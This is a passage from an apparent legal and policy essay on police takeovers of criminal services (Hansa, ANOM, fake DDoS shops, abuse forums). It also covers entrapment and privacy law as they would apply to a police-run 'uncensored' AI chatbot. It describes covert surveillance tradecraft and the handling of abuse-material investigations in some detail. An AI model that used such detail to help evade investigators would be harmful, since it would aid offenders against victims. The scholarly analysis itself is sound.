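An Italian officer gained a position of control without seizing anything. In 2024, US investigators told the Italian police about New Saga, a private Telegram group for abuse material. According to the police account in Met's *Vasta operazione della la Polizia di Stato arrestati 17 membri*, cryptocurrency payments led them to one administrator, a 24-year-old from Campania, and they searched his home that May. They then began an undercover operation called Fly Trap, which continued into 2025.

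The administrators rebuilt the group under new names whenever Telegram closed it. They eventually trusted an undercover officer enough to make him a co-administrator of several versions. The organizers talked among themselves in a private channel, "La Sala dei Re" (the Hall of Kings). The community had more than 1,000 members, who had to pay or contribute new material to stay. Lrytas' *Italija išardė vaikų išnaudojimo tinklą, infiltravusi į jį policijos pareigūną* (2026) puts the payments at three to nine dollars.

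During the undercover work, police acquired about 283 gigabytes of illegal material, including more than 22,000 videos and 34,000 images. They announced 17 arrests in September 2026. Orlando (2026) reports in *Pedopornografia, maxi operazione della polizia* that police held six people under court orders, detained one as a suspect and caught ten in the act. One of the six later moved to house arrest because of his health. Police searched the homes of the ten and found large amounts of abuse material. Lrytas adds that Italy linked 996 accounts to 98 countries and passed the information to foreign police, who have made further arrests.

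Those 996 accounts are almost as many as the group had members, which suggests how much an administrator can see. But the investigation continues, and the public statements leave out what the officer did as co-administrator. A co-administrator might approve newcomers, settle disputes or keep the group running after a closure. The police say the administrators' methods increased the amount of material available, but they don't explain whether their own officer's work contributed.

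### Hansa: catching buyers as they moved

Dutch police used a takeover to damage trust in a whole market. On 20 June 2017 they took control of Hansa, a Tor market that mainly sold drugs, after German police arrested its two administrators. They ran it for 27 days. On about 5 July, the FBI and its partners closed a larger market, AlphaBay, without announcing it. AlphaBay's customers looked for another place to trade, and Europol reported an eightfold rise in Hansa's new members.

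According to Greenberg's (2018) account in *Wired*, the Dutch police rewrote the site's code to record passwords and to save buyers' messages, which often contained delivery addresses, before they were encrypted. They also stopped the site from removing location data from sellers' photographs. They then deleted the existing photographs and blamed a technical fault, so that sellers would upload them again. Trade continued, with about 27,000 transactions during the 27 days. The police did ban the sale of fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts, and they intercepted some packages.

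They passed at least 10,000 foreign delivery addresses to Europol. An address doesn't prove who placed an order, because anyone can have a package sent to someone else's home. In the Netherlands, officers visited some buyers just to tell them that the police knew what they had done.

*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied sellers who moved to Dream Market, the next large market. Sellers from AlphaBay tended to keep their names and encryption keys, and with them their reputations, while those from Hansa more often took new identities or did not reappear. A seller who abandons a trusted name loses customers, so the Hansa takeover seems to have hurt sellers more than an ordinary closure would have. However, the study could follow sellers only through names, keys and similar traces, so it could not distinguish a seller who changed all of these from one who retired. Dream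 Market continued to trade until 2019.

### ANOM: a phone company run for its customers' messages

The FBI secretly controlled the ANOM phone service from its beginnings. After US authorities shut down Phantom Secure, an encrypted phone company, in 2018, an informant offered the FBI a new product he was developing for the same customers. The phones looked ordinary but contained a hidden messaging app. The app attached a master key to every message, which let the police decrypt and store a copy.

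The informant first supplied about 50 phones to trusted distributors in Australia, where the Australian Federal Police monitored them under a court order. Criminals then recommended the phones to each other. An FBI affidavit of May 2021 describes more than 20 million messages from about 11,800 devices in over 90 countries. A European country that the FBI did not name hosted a server and sent its contents to the United States three times a week. The FBI did not review messages from phones in the United States.

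Police ended the operation on 7 and 8 June 2021 and announced more than 800 arrests, along with seizures of drugs, weapons and cash. They also said they had acted on more than 100 threats to people's lives. The customers were planning real crimes on the phones, and police could warn potential victims or stop shipments, whereas they could not take back a picture once it had been shared. Yet police could not act on everything without making customers suspicious, and only the police know what they allowed to go ahead.

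Defendants in Germany objected that no German judge could have approved such broad surveillance, and that nobody could check the order from the unnamed country. On 9 January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice allowed ANOM messages as evidence of serious crimes. It held that German law decides whether a German court may use evidence, and that German judges don't have to check whether foreign police followed their own country's law. It also reasoned that buying one of the phones was grounds for suspicion, because they were expensive and circulated among criminals.

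In Australia, defendants argued that copying their messages was an unlawful interception. South Australia's Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024, essentially because the app sent a separate copy, so police had not intercepted the original as it crossed the network. The federal parliament then passed a law confirming that the evidence had not come from interception, and the High Court upheld that law in October 2025. Police elsewhere should be careful about relying on this outcome, since few governments will change the law to protect a single operation.

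### Fake shops for cyberattacks

The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) has come closest to building a fake AI misuse service. In March 2023 it revealed that it had been running several websites where it pretended to sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or game server with traffic until it stops working. Several thousand people had accessed the sites. Anyone who registered gave their details to investigators but received no attack tools.

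The agency said that police would warn users in Britain about the law and that it would pass information about users elsewhere to foreign police. It replaced one of the sites with a notice explaining what had happened, leaving people unsure which of the remaining attack services were fake. Many customers of such services are teenagers who want to beat someone at a video game, so a warning is often more sensible than a prosecution.

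Collier and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied a much less deceptive measure in *Booting the Booters*. The NCA bought search advertisements warning people that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Telling some customers that they were breaking the law may have been enough to deter them, although other differences between the two countries could also explain the result.

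*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) examined the wider international campaign that included the fake sites. Police seized attack services in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Over half of those seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second returned, typically within two. The returning sites lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 percent after the first wave, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had little measurable effect. Forum users became more worried about which sites they could trust, but the team could not separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures.

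### Who is harmed while the site stays up

Police who keep an abuse forum running argue that closing it would identify almost nobody. The FBI told the courts that if it had simply removed Playpen, another site would have appeared within 24 hours. Some members were abusing children at the time, and investigators could not reach those children without finding the members.

Høydal and colleagues, like the Norwegian police, regard every download of an abuse image as a new abuse of the child in it. Through a lawyer, they reached the mother of an American girl whose pictures members had shared on Childs Play. The mother was shocked that the police had been running the site. Unicef and Amnesty International argued that police who share such images violate children's rights under international law. Defense lawyers also argue that the state was committing the same crime it was prosecuting their clients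 for.

Police takeovers have caused real harm and brought real benefits, but police statements often credit them with results they did not produce. The FBI found Chase through the exposed server, his email accounts and his payments before it began running Playpen. Identifying ordinary members did depend on running the site, because only the hacking software could get past Tor. Those members included most of the people prosecuted for hands-on abuse and for producing abuse material.

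It is also hard to say how much viewing the police could have prevented. Most of the files behind Playpen's 67,000 links were on other companies' servers, so closing the site would have removed the links and passwords for a while, but not the files. Some visitors would have found them through another forum. The images that Argos posted are harder to excuse, because officers chose them and nobody else would have posted them in WarHead's name.

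The evidence supports the FBI's decision to run Playpen for two weeks better than Argos's decision to run Childs Play for eleven months. The FBI met regularly to decide whether to continue, posted no images and can cite dozens of American children it helped. Argos may have helped as many or more, but it has never published how many offenders or children it identified in each month. If most of the identifications came in the first few weeks, the remaining months exposed victims again for very little benefit. Reading every private message for signs of immediate danger also gets harder as a forum grows, and the Norwegian case is an example of what police can miss.

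### What would change with a seized AI service

When the FBI ran Playpen, it left other people's links in place and posted none of its own. An image generator creates a new picture for each request. If police seized an "uncensored" generator whose customers use it to make CSAM and kept it running, they would be producing illegal images on their own computers. Those images could show real children if customers had uploaded photographs of them, and customers could pass the images on to anyone.

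The operation would also be harder to defend in court. The First Circuit has suggested that the outrageous-conduct defense might succeed where officers are so involved that they have created the crime. A court could still find that the customer chose to type the request, just as Anzalone chose to download. But the FBI's conduct was already close to the legal limit when it only left links in place.

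Police would also have less need to keep an AI service running than a Tor forum, whose old logs do not identify its visitors. An AI service may hold payment records, email addresses, uploaded photographs and months of prompts, all of which investigators could copy on the first day. If customers had paid anonymously and connected through Tor, these records would be less useful and police would have a stronger argument for keeping the service running.

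An AI service also gives police an excuse that Playpen did not. Customers are used to models that are slow, overloaded or offline for maintenance, so an error message need not make them suspicious for the first day or two. Police could choose among several ways of operating:

| What police do | What they learn | What customers still get |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the server and close it | Past prompts, accounts and payments, if the operator kept them | Nothing |
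| Keep the login page but report that the model is overloaded | Current customers' connections and new requests | Nothing, though many will soon leave |
| Answer lawful requests and let the others fail | More requests over a longer period | Ordinary answers, and whatever harmful ones the filter misses |
| Run the service unchanged | The most, for as long as customers trust it | New abuse images, malicious code or instructions |

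The second option is close to what the NCA did, but a list of registered customers would be weaker evidence of criminal intent. Someone who registers to buy DDoS attacks probably intends to attack something, while someone who joins an uncensored AI service may want erotic fiction between adults or a chatbot that doesn't refuse harmless questions. Police would need to read what each person asked for, including private and often embarrassing requests from many people who had done nothing illegal.

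Police would probably also gain less from running an AI service than from running an abuse forum. Forum members sometimes describe what they are doing to a child, which gives investigators a reason to act the same day. A prompt for an invented picture may reveal nothing about any real child, although an uploaded photograph could lead police to one. In a service that writes malicious code, the useful clue would be the intended victim's name, and police could warn that victim without supplying the code.

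Anzalone's lawyers suggested that the FBI could have protected real children by replacing their pictures with computer-generated ones. This would not help police running a seized image generator, because its customers come for computer-generated pictures, which are also illegal where the law treats them as CSAM.

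## Entrapment: when the lure creates the crime

When police build and advertise an AI service, rather than seize one that people already use, a customer they arrest can argue that he would have done nothing wrong without the advertisement. This is a claim of entrapment, that the state caused the crime it is prosecuting. Courts in North America and Europe let police deceive suspects but forbid them to create crimes, and they disagree about how to tell the two apart.

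American federal courts mainly ask whether the defendant was ready to commit the crime before any agent approached him. English, Canadian and European courts look mainly at how the police behaved. The results differ most when officers badger an experienced criminal into one more offense. An American jury may convict him because he was willing all along, while a Canadian judge may halt the case because of the badgering.

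### American law and the willing defendant

In July 1930, a federal Prohibition agent posing as a tourist visited a man named Sorrells and chatted with him about their experiences in World War I. The agent asked for liquor three times. Sorrells refused twice, then sold him half a gallon of whiskey. The trial judge would not let the jury consider entrapment. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court ruled that the judge should have let the jury consider it. The court reasoned that Congress could not have meant the law to punish otherwise innocent people whom officials had lured into breaking it.

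The federal entrapment defense depends on inducement and predisposition. Inducement means that the government did more than offer an opportunity, for example by pleading or by exploiting a friendship. Predisposition means that the defendant was already willing to commit the crime. Once there is evidence of inducement, the prosecution must prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt, or the defendant is entitled to an acquittal. A jury usually decides whether there was entrapment, according to the US Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases*. A defendant may deny the crime and plead entrapment in the same trial.

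In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a US Supreme Court case, an informer named Kalchinian pressured Sherman into getting him drugs. They met at a doctor's office where both were apparently being treated for drug addiction. Kalchinian said his treatment wasn't working and asked where he could get narcotics. Sherman refused, then evaded the question and hesitated, but eventually began buying drugs and sharing them. Prosecutors pointed to his two earlier drug convictions, but the justices held that convictions five and nine years old did not prove that a man who was trying to quit had been ready to sell. They ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. They also held the government responsible for Kalchinian's actions, since he was awaiting sentence on drug charges even though he was unpaid.

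Four justices agreed with the result but wanted a different test. Justice Frankfurter, writing for them, called it "sheer fiction" that Congress had meant to exempt people like Sherman, who had done what the statute prohibited. He would have asked only whether the police had fallen below proper standards for using government power. The majority worried that prosecutors might never convict anyone of a crime committed in secret if they could not answer a claim of inducement by proving that the defendant was willing anyway.

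In *United States v. Russell* (1973), an undercover agent gave a group of methamphetamine makers 100 grams of a scarce chemical in return for half of the drug they made with it. An appeals court overturned the conviction of one member, Russell, because it found the agent's involvement "intolerable", but the US Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. The group had made the drug before the agent arrived and obtained more of the chemical without him, and Russell conceded that he might have been predisposed to commit the crime. The majority also noted that criminals will not trust an undercover agent who has nothing of value to offer. A court applying the same reasoning would probably allow a prosecution in which an agent had brought a working jailbreak to a group that was already writing malware.

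The leading case on prolonged, long-distance lures is the US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In February 1984, Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old farmer in Nebraska, legally ordered two magazines with photographs of nude boys. Three months later, Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children by mail. Postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookseller's mailing list, and from January 1985 two agencies wrote to him posing as five invented organizations, several of which claimed to defend sexual freedom against censorship, and a pen pal. After 26 months of mailings, the agencies offered him illegal material, and he ordered it. Officers who searched his house found no other sign that he collected such images.

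The justices threw out the conviction by five votes to four. They held that the prosecution had to prove Jacobson was predisposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him, and that his earlier, legal purchase proved only a general inclination. He was willing by the time he broke the law, but the government may have made him so. If agents had simply offered him the material and he had promptly ordered it, the entrapment defense would probably have failed.

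Justice O'Connor wrote in dissent that Jacobson had received two illegal offers and accepted both. She feared that the ruling would discourage police from advertising the attractions of a crime, as real sellers do. Police offering an uncensored chatbot could face this problem, because a realistic advertisement would naturally promise freedom from the big AI companies' censorship. An appeal to resist censorship counted against the government in Jacobson's case, though one advertisement puts far less pressure on anyone than 26 months of letters.

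### Outrageous government conduct

An American defendant who was plainly willing to commit the crime can still argue outrageous government conduct, though this argument failed for the users of Playpen. As the US Department of Justice's *Entrapment—Outrageous Government Conduct* explains, the argument assumes the defendant was predisposed, and he asks the judge to dismiss the charges under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal proceedings. It grew out of a remark in Russell's case, where the US Supreme Court said it might "some day" encounter police conduct bad enough to bar a prosecution.

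In 1976, the US Supreme Court ruled against a man named Hampton, who said that a government informer had supplied the heroin he sold to government agents. Three justices thought that a predisposed defendant could never argue that the government's conduct violated due process. Two others voted against Hampton but refused to rule out that argument for every case, and the three dissenters would have gone further in his favor. The argument therefore survived, though it hardly ever succeeds.

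One of the rare successes was *United States v. Twigg*, which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided in 1978. A government informer proposed a methamphetamine laboratory to an acquaintance. The government supplied the main chemical, some glassware and a farmhouse, and the informer, who had the expertise, did most of the work. The court overturned the convictions. In *United States v. Black* (2013), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of men whom agents had recruited to rob a drug house that did not exist. The agents' informer had looked for recruits in bars in rough parts of Phoenix without suspecting anyone in particular. This troubled the judges, but two of the three gave more weight to the men's eagerness to join in and their boasts about earlier robberies.

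These cases suggest that police could go too far if their chatbot wrote working ransomware for someone who could not program. The police would be supplying the skill as well as the materials, as they did for Twigg. In Russell's case, they had only added an ingredient to an existing business. But courts have seldom followed *Twigg*.

### England and the unexceptional opportunity

English law has no defense of entrapment, but a judge who finds that it occurred halts ("stays") the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. The defendant may well be guilty, but the court refuses to help the state punish a crime the state created. Before the House of Lords set out the modern rule in *R v Looseley* (2001), judges criticized entrapment and sometimes excluded the evidence. They can still exclude it, but a stay is now the usual remedy.

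The Court of Appeal's *R v TL* (2018) quotes the main test from that ruling. Lord Nicholls asked whether the police had done no more than give the defendant "an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime", meaning that they had behaved as other people might in the same circumstances. The Lords decided two cases together. In one, Looseley readily sold heroin to an undercover officer who had phoned and asked for it, as any customer might, and his conviction stood. In the other, officers won a man's goodwill with cheap contraband cigarettes and then kept asking him for heroin, although he told them he wasn't really involved with it. The trial judge had stopped that prosecution, and the Lords agreed.

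Police do not always need to suspect a particular person before setting a trap. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of officers in Essex investigating thefts from vehicles, who left a van open with cartons of cigarettes in view and arrested the men who took them. If those men had never thought of stealing before, he said, that was "their hard luck". The trap was acceptable because it was part of an authorized investigation into actual thefts. A policeman who set the same trap on his own initiative, in a place with no such problem, would be abusing state power.

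### Canada and the online space

Canadian courts have examined internet lures most closely. Under their basic rule, from *R. v. Mack* (1988), police entrap a person if they offer an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonably suspecting that the person is already involved in crime, unless they are conducting a "bona fide inquiry". Police also entrap a person if they induce the crime, even when they have good grounds for suspicion. The accused has to prove entrapment, and the only remedy is a stay of proceedings, which a judge should grant only in the clearest cases.

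An inquiry is bona fide when police reasonably suspect that crime is occurring in a precisely defined space and genuinely intend to investigate and suppress it. They may then offer anyone associated with the space an opportunity to commit a crime. Reasonable suspicion requires only that crime is possible, not probable, but it must rest on facts that a judge can check. In a 1991 case, the space was six blocks of central Vancouver where police suspected heavy drug dealing.

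A telephone number can also count as a space that police investigate. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) concerned two men whose numbers police had received in unverified tips about drug dealing. Officers called each number and arranged to buy drugs. In Ahmad's case, the conversation gave the officer grounds for suspicion before he proposed a purchase, so the conviction stood. In the other man's case, the officer offered the opportunity first, and the court halted the prosecution by five votes to four. The majority held that an officer offers an opportunity to traffic drugs when the other person can commit the offense just by answering yes to the officer's question. The four dissenters would have allowed such an offer if police had a specific factual reason to investigate a narrowly defined space, because a call to one number affects very few people.

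A police operation on a website can affect thousands of people. *R. v. Ramelson* (2022) is one of four rulings that the Supreme Court of Canada issued on the same day about a single operation. *Online Entrapment* (Gorman, 2023) compares these rulings with the law in the United States and other countries. Police in York Region, near Toronto, posted advertisements in the escort section of the website Backpage. The advertisements gave the age as 18, the lowest the site allowed, but hinted at someone younger. Once a man agreed to pay for sex, the officer revealed that the supposed escort was under age. If he still wanted to meet, police arrested him at a hotel.

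The court said that an entire website will rarely be precise enough, because most sites have many uses. How police act online may matter as much as where they act, and judges should consider the number of people affected, the privacy those people expect, the effect on free expression, and whether a less intrusive method would work. Here the space was one kind of advertisement in Backpage's local escort section, not the whole site. The police advertisements could not be grounds for suspicion, because they did not exist until officers wrote them. They were acceptable because they imitated real ones, which an experienced inspector had linked to the sale of sex by minors. His colleagues had found nine minors there in a two-week search that began in December 2013, shortly before the operation.

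The ruling also lets police offer a somewhat different crime from the one they suspect, if the two crimes are rationally connected and the offer is proportionate. Officers who had evidence of men seeking girls under 18 could therefore pose as girls of 14. By the same reasoning, police who suspect that a forum's members write phishing emails could perhaps offer them a tool for stealing passwords, but surely not abuse images.

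### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a defendant's trial was fair under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, not whether he is guilty. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers posing as heroin buyers went to the home of a man who had no criminal record and was not under investigation. He had no heroin at home, so he got some from someone else. The court held that the officers had incited the crime rather than investigating in an "essentially passive manner", which made his trial unfair from the start.

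*Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008) concerned a prosecutor who took a bribe after an anti-corruption officer had someone repeatedly offer it to him. The government argued that the officer had started on his own initiative, but the court held the state responsible. It also held that the prosecution must disprove any plausible claim of incitement, whereas in Canada the defendant must prove entrapment.

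*Bannikova v. Russia* (2010) organized the court's approach into two steps. The judges first ask whether the police had good reason to suspect existing criminal activity and whether they stayed essentially passive. If that remains unclear, the judges ask whether the national courts properly examined the entrapment claim. Bannikova lost because recordings of her telephone calls suggested she had been planning to sell cannabis before the undercover buyer appeared.

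The German courts in *Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020) had accepted that the police contributed to a drug crime and had shortened the sentences, but the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough. A national court must exclude all evidence that came from the incitement or do something with the same effect. Under the ruling, a person whom the police never contacted can also complain that they incited him through someone else. This could matter for customers recruited by a reseller whom the police had encouraged.

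### Lures that private people set

Companies and volunteers set many of the lures for people who misuse AI, and courts treat these differently from police lures. In *R v TL*, a man who ran a group called Predator Hunters joined a dating app posing as a 14-year-old girl. Someone using TL's phone arranged to meet her for sex, and the group tipped off the police. The trial judge applied the rules for police and halted the case because nobody had shown reasonable suspicion that people were using the app for such crimes.

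The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It explained that judges stop entrapment cases to keep the state from misusing its power, and that there is no such misuse when a private citizen sets the trap. A private person's conduct could still be so bad that relying on the evidence would compromise the court's integrity, but the judges knew of no reported case in which that had happened. They also thought that TL would have lost even if the hunter had been a police officer, because the hunter gave the girl's age in his first reply and never took the lead.

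Stark, in *Non-state Entrapment*, argues that this test for halting a case is too strict. Purshouse, in *‘Paedophile Hunters’, Criminal Procedure, and Fundamental Human Rights*, also finds that English law gives the hunters' targets too little protection. A person who gives in to months of pressure is no more to blame when it comes from a volunteer than when it comes from police. Police are also subject to codes of practice and supervision that volunteers lack. But if courts excused everyone who was tempted by another person, many ordinary accomplices could claim the same excuse.

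American law draws the line even more sharply, because a defendant tempted by a private person has no entrapment defense at all. In Russell's case, the US Supreme Court acknowledged that critics found this anomalous but kept the rule. However, a court can treat pressure from someone who works informally with the police as the government's, as happened with Kalchinian, an unpaid informer, in Sherman's case.

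A provider can ask a suspicious user leading questions, as Wu and colleagues' bait model does, without entrapping anyone in the legal sense. Entrapment law applies only to prosecutions, and the provider is usually deciding whether to close an account. If detectives asked the provider to question a suspect this way so that they could charge him, a court would probably treat the questions as coming from the police.

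### A police chatbot that answers anything

Suppose police put an AI model online under an invented brand and advertise it on Telegram as "answers anything, no logs". They could run it in four ways.

| What the police do | United States | England and Wales | Canada | European Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only log visitors | No crime | No crime | No crime | No crime |
| Wait for an illegal request | Case probably stands | Probably stands if police were investigating real crime among the people they reached | Stands if police reasonably suspected crime in a precise online space | Probably stands if police had good reason for the operation |
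| Suggest a crime | Stands if the user was already willing | Doubtful, unless real sellers do the same and police had grounds for suspicion | Fails without reasonable suspicion of the user or the space | Probably fails without earlier evidence against the user |
| Press a reluctant user | Fails unless prosecutors prove that he was willing before | Fails | Fails | Fails |

These are predictions, since no court has ruled on such a chatbot. They also assume that the user committed a crime, which is often harder to prove.

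If the police only log visitors to a honeypot chatbot, they have nobody to prosecute, because it is legal to visit a chatbot and to want one that doesn't refuse. The log would also be poor evidence of predisposition in a later case. In Jacobson v. United States, the Supreme Court gave little weight to a general inclination toward a range of conduct that includes lawful acts.

If the police wait for an illegal request, whether the user has committed a crime depends largely on what he asks for. A user who asks for a sexual image of a real child may be guilty of attempting to obtain CSAM even if the chatbot returns an error message. Asking for ransomware is less clear. In England, it is an offense to obtain a program intending to use it for hacking, so the request might count as an attempt, but prosecutors would have to prove the intention. A message that names the company to attack would help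 them do so, but a request for code alone could come from a student. A conspiracy charge would fail under American federal law if the user dealt only with the chatbot and the officers behind it, because a conspiracy requires another person who genuinely agrees. Asking for erotic fiction about adults or a rude poem about a politician is ordinarily not a crime, and it doesn't break this provider's rules because the provider has none.

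American prosecutors would most easily overcome an entrapment defense from a user who typed a clearly criminal request soon after arriving, because he wrote it himself and his readiness is evidence of predisposition. The FBI guidelines that the court cited in Jacobson's case allowed agents to offer an inducement without suspecting a particular person, provided they had designed the opportunity to attract people already disposed to commit the crime. The promise "Answers anything" hardly meets that condition, though an advertisement in a channel that sells stolen data comes closer.

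The place matters even more in Canada, where police would need evidence that similar chatbots were already on offer in that place and that people were using them for the suspected crime. Police could also argue that an empty text box isn't an offer to commit a crime. The Supreme Court of Canada held that York police made their offer only when they revealed the age, not when they posted the advertisement. But if a service promises to do whatever the user types, police have arguably made the offer as soon as the first screen appears.

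Suppose the police chatbot greets new users with sample requests, one of which is "Write a program that locks a company's files until it pays". Clicking on that request shows far less commitment than thinking of it unprompted. An American court might still regard the sample as merely an opportunity to commit the crime. An English judge would ask whether real criminal services greet customers that way, and why the police chose to test these people. Under the European rule, it is difficult to call the officers passive, because they wrote the criminal request themselves.

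Police could end up suggesting a crime by accident. Chatbots commonly end an answer by proposing a next step, and a model without safeguards might follow a harmless explanation of encryption with an offer to turn it into ransomware. The defendant's lawyers would say that the state had suggested the crime, and replying that no officer had read the message before it was sent would be a weak answer. Police who want only to wait for a suspect to propose a crime would have to stop the model from making suggestions, and keep complete transcripts to prove that it made none.

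In the last version, the user says he only wanted to see what the model could do. The chatbot answers that everyone else is making money, offers him a free month and writes to him again the next day. This is close to what Kalchinian did to Sherman. In Canada it is entrapment even if police already had good grounds to suspect the user. An American jury could still convict him if prosecutors proved he had been selling ransomware before he saw the advertisement.

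### The FBI as victim and attacker

In a real operation from 2026, FBI staff played both the victim and the criminal. Thalen (2026), in *To Catch a Ransomware Scammer, FBI Posed as Both Victim and Attacker*, reports that an indictment filed in Rhode Island in November charges Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, who ran a data recovery company in Florida, with three counts of wire fraud. The company allegedly told ransomware victims that it could restore their files without paying a ransom, but prosecutors say Palacio secretly bought the decryption keys from the gangs and charged his clients more than he had paid.

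In June, an FBI agent posed as a representative of a fictitious business in Rhode Island. Another FBI employee, posing as the gang, encrypted some files on the business's computer and left a ransom note. The agent told Palacio's company that the business did not want to pay the ransom. Palacio charged $2,750 for an assessment and emailed the supposed gang to ask for its lowest price. His company billed the business $13,260 for the recovery, and the FBI paid. He then tried to bargain the gang down from about $13,000 to $4,000, settled at $6,000, and received the decryption key. According to the indictment, the company made $10,010 from the deal.

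No court has ruled on the case yet, but an entrapment claim looks weak. The alleged crime is the lie about how the company would recover the files, and nothing in the reported exchanges suggests that the FBI proposed that lie. The indictment also lists real businesses as victims, including one in Kansas that allegedly paid $720,000, of which about $445,000 went to the gang. If prosecutors can prove that the company was deceiving clients before June, they will have the evidence of predisposition that they lacked against Jacobson.

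The operation would probably pass the English test too, because real victims ask recovery companies for help and real gangs haggle. Courts in Canada and Strasbourg would want to know what evidence the FBI had against the company before its agent made contact. Controlling both sides gives investigators an unusual power to make the crime more tempting, for example by selling the key for almost nothing. Here, Palacio asked for a lower price and the FBI employee answered with a higher one. The case would look different if the agent had asked Palacio to pretend that no ransom had been paid, for instance to deceive an insurer.

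The sting gives little support to the police chatbot because the FBI approached one company as a customer and asked for a service that the company already claimed to sell. The police who run the chatbot are the sellers, and they don't know who will use it.

### Thousands of visitors and no suspicion

Civil liberties groups object that online lures test the honesty of many people whom nobody suspects. In a brief to the Supreme Court of Canada, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2021) warned that unless police define the online space narrowly, an investigation could reach "hundreds (if not thousands) of innocent people". Defenders reply that only the willing respond. In York Region, a man had to choose an advertisement, send a text and arrange to pay for sex before the officer mentioned the age, and police arrested only those who still came to the hotel.

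The operation's record gives some support to both sides. It led to 104 arrests in 20 days online and drew so many replies that officers stopped using email. Most of the people who replied seem to have withdrawn as soon as they learned the age, which suggests the design did separate the willing from the rest. But those who withdrew had already described their sexual preferences to a police officer. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the operation had probably affected many people who would not have offended on their own, and called this a legitimate concern.

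Being willing to accept an offer is also different from looking for one. The inspector who designed the operation knew it would catch men who were not seeking a minor but would not object to one, and some of them might never have had the chance otherwise. The court allowed this because Parliament had made the agreement itself a crime, whether or not the man had wanted a minor to begin with. That reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot, because someone who idly asks for malicious code and never uses it may not have committed any crime that police could use to justify the test.

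The reply is strongest when the police chatbot only waits for the user to raise a crime, because a user who describes one in his own words has shown more initiative than one who accepts a suggestion. It is weaker as a defense of the advertisement, since "unrestricted" attracts novelists and hobbyists as well as criminals. The size of the operation also matters. Officers in York Region had to type every message, which limited how many people they could test, but AI-run identities could hold thousands of conversations at once.

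Police could help a court judge whether a lure created the crime by counting how many people visited, how many asked for something illegal and how many left when the subject came up. They would have to do this without keeping more personal information than they need. The York officers never counted the replies, so nobody knows how many people they tested for each man they arrested.

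## Privacy law and the line between company and police

In the United States, police usually need no warrant to collect what people type into a police chatbot that falsely promises "no logs", because a person who talks to an undercover officer has disclosed his words to the police, even if he doesn't know it. Police usually do need a warrant to get the same words from an AI company's records. But the company can read those records without a warrant and may pass on some of what it finds, so courts have to decide when a company is searching on behalf of the police.

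### The risk of a false friend

In 1962, Jimmy Hoffa, the president of the Teamsters union, was on trial in Nashville. Edward Partin, a local union official, kept visiting his hotel suite, heard him talk about bribing jurors, and told federal agents. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the US Supreme Court upheld Hoffa's later conviction for jury tampering. It held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, does not protect a wrongdoer who confides in someone who then reports him.

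On the same day, the court ruled against a man named Lewis, who had invited an undercover federal narcotics agent into his home and sold him marijuana. The justices held that a home where someone sells drugs to outsiders deserves no more protection than a shop, and noted that the agent had seen and taken nothing beyond what the sale involved. In *United States v. White* (1971), an informer wore a hidden radio transmitter while agents listened. Four justices reasoned that anyone who accepts the risk that a companion will repeat a conversation also accepts the risk that the companion will transmit it. A fifth justice cast the deciding vote on other grounds. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that people would speak much less freely if they had to assume that the government might be recording any conversation.

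American courts have applied this rule online. In a 2012 New York gang case, a suspect had restricted his Facebook posts to friends, and one of them let investigators read the posts. A federal judge found no violation. Massachusetts's highest court reached a similar result in 2022 about a man who had accepted a Snapchat friend request from an undercover officer without knowing who the officer was.

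By the same reasoning, an officer who joins an invitation-only jailbreak server can read and save what members post there without a warrant. The rule covers only what members reveal to the officer's persona. If he guesses a member's password and reads her private messages to someone else, he has searched her account. In voice channels, federal wiretap law lets any participant record the conversation, but about a dozen states, including California and Florida, generally require everyone's consent, with some exceptions for police.

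### The same conversation in Canada and Europe

Canada's Supreme Court rejected the reasoning of *White* in 1990. It accepted that a listener may always repeat what he hears, but held that the state needs a judge's permission to make a secret recording. *R. v. Mills* (2019) tested that rule on written messages. A Newfoundland officer had posed on Facebook as a 14-year-old girl, and Mills, who was 32, wrote to her there and by email. The officer saved the messages with screenshot software without a judge's permission.

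All seven judges upheld the conviction, but they disagreed about why. Three thought an adult cannot reasonably expect privacy in messages to a child he does not know, at least where police have invented the child and so know they are not intruding on a real relationship. Two thought there had been no search, because the officer was the person Mills was writing to and written messages leave a record. A sixth judge agreed with both groups. The seventh thought police had needed permission, though she would still have admitted the evidence. Only the reasoning about children had a majority, so an officer who poses as an adult hobbyist in a jailbreak group cannot safely rely on *Mills*.

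Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The state may interfere only if a law allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights applied a version of the false-friend rule in *Lüdi v. Switzerland* (1992), holding that a man arranging a large cocaine deal had to accept the risk of meeting an undercover officer. But the court treats record-keeping separately, and in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) it held that even public information can fall within a person's private life once the authorities systematically collect and store it.

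The court applied this approach to Telegram in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow police had taken screenshots of a peaceful protester from a public channel and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. The court found a breach of Article 8. A European police unit that archives a jailbreak channel for years needs a clear legal basis even if anyone can read the channel, although tracking someone who sells stolen keys is much easier to justify than tracking a peaceful protester.

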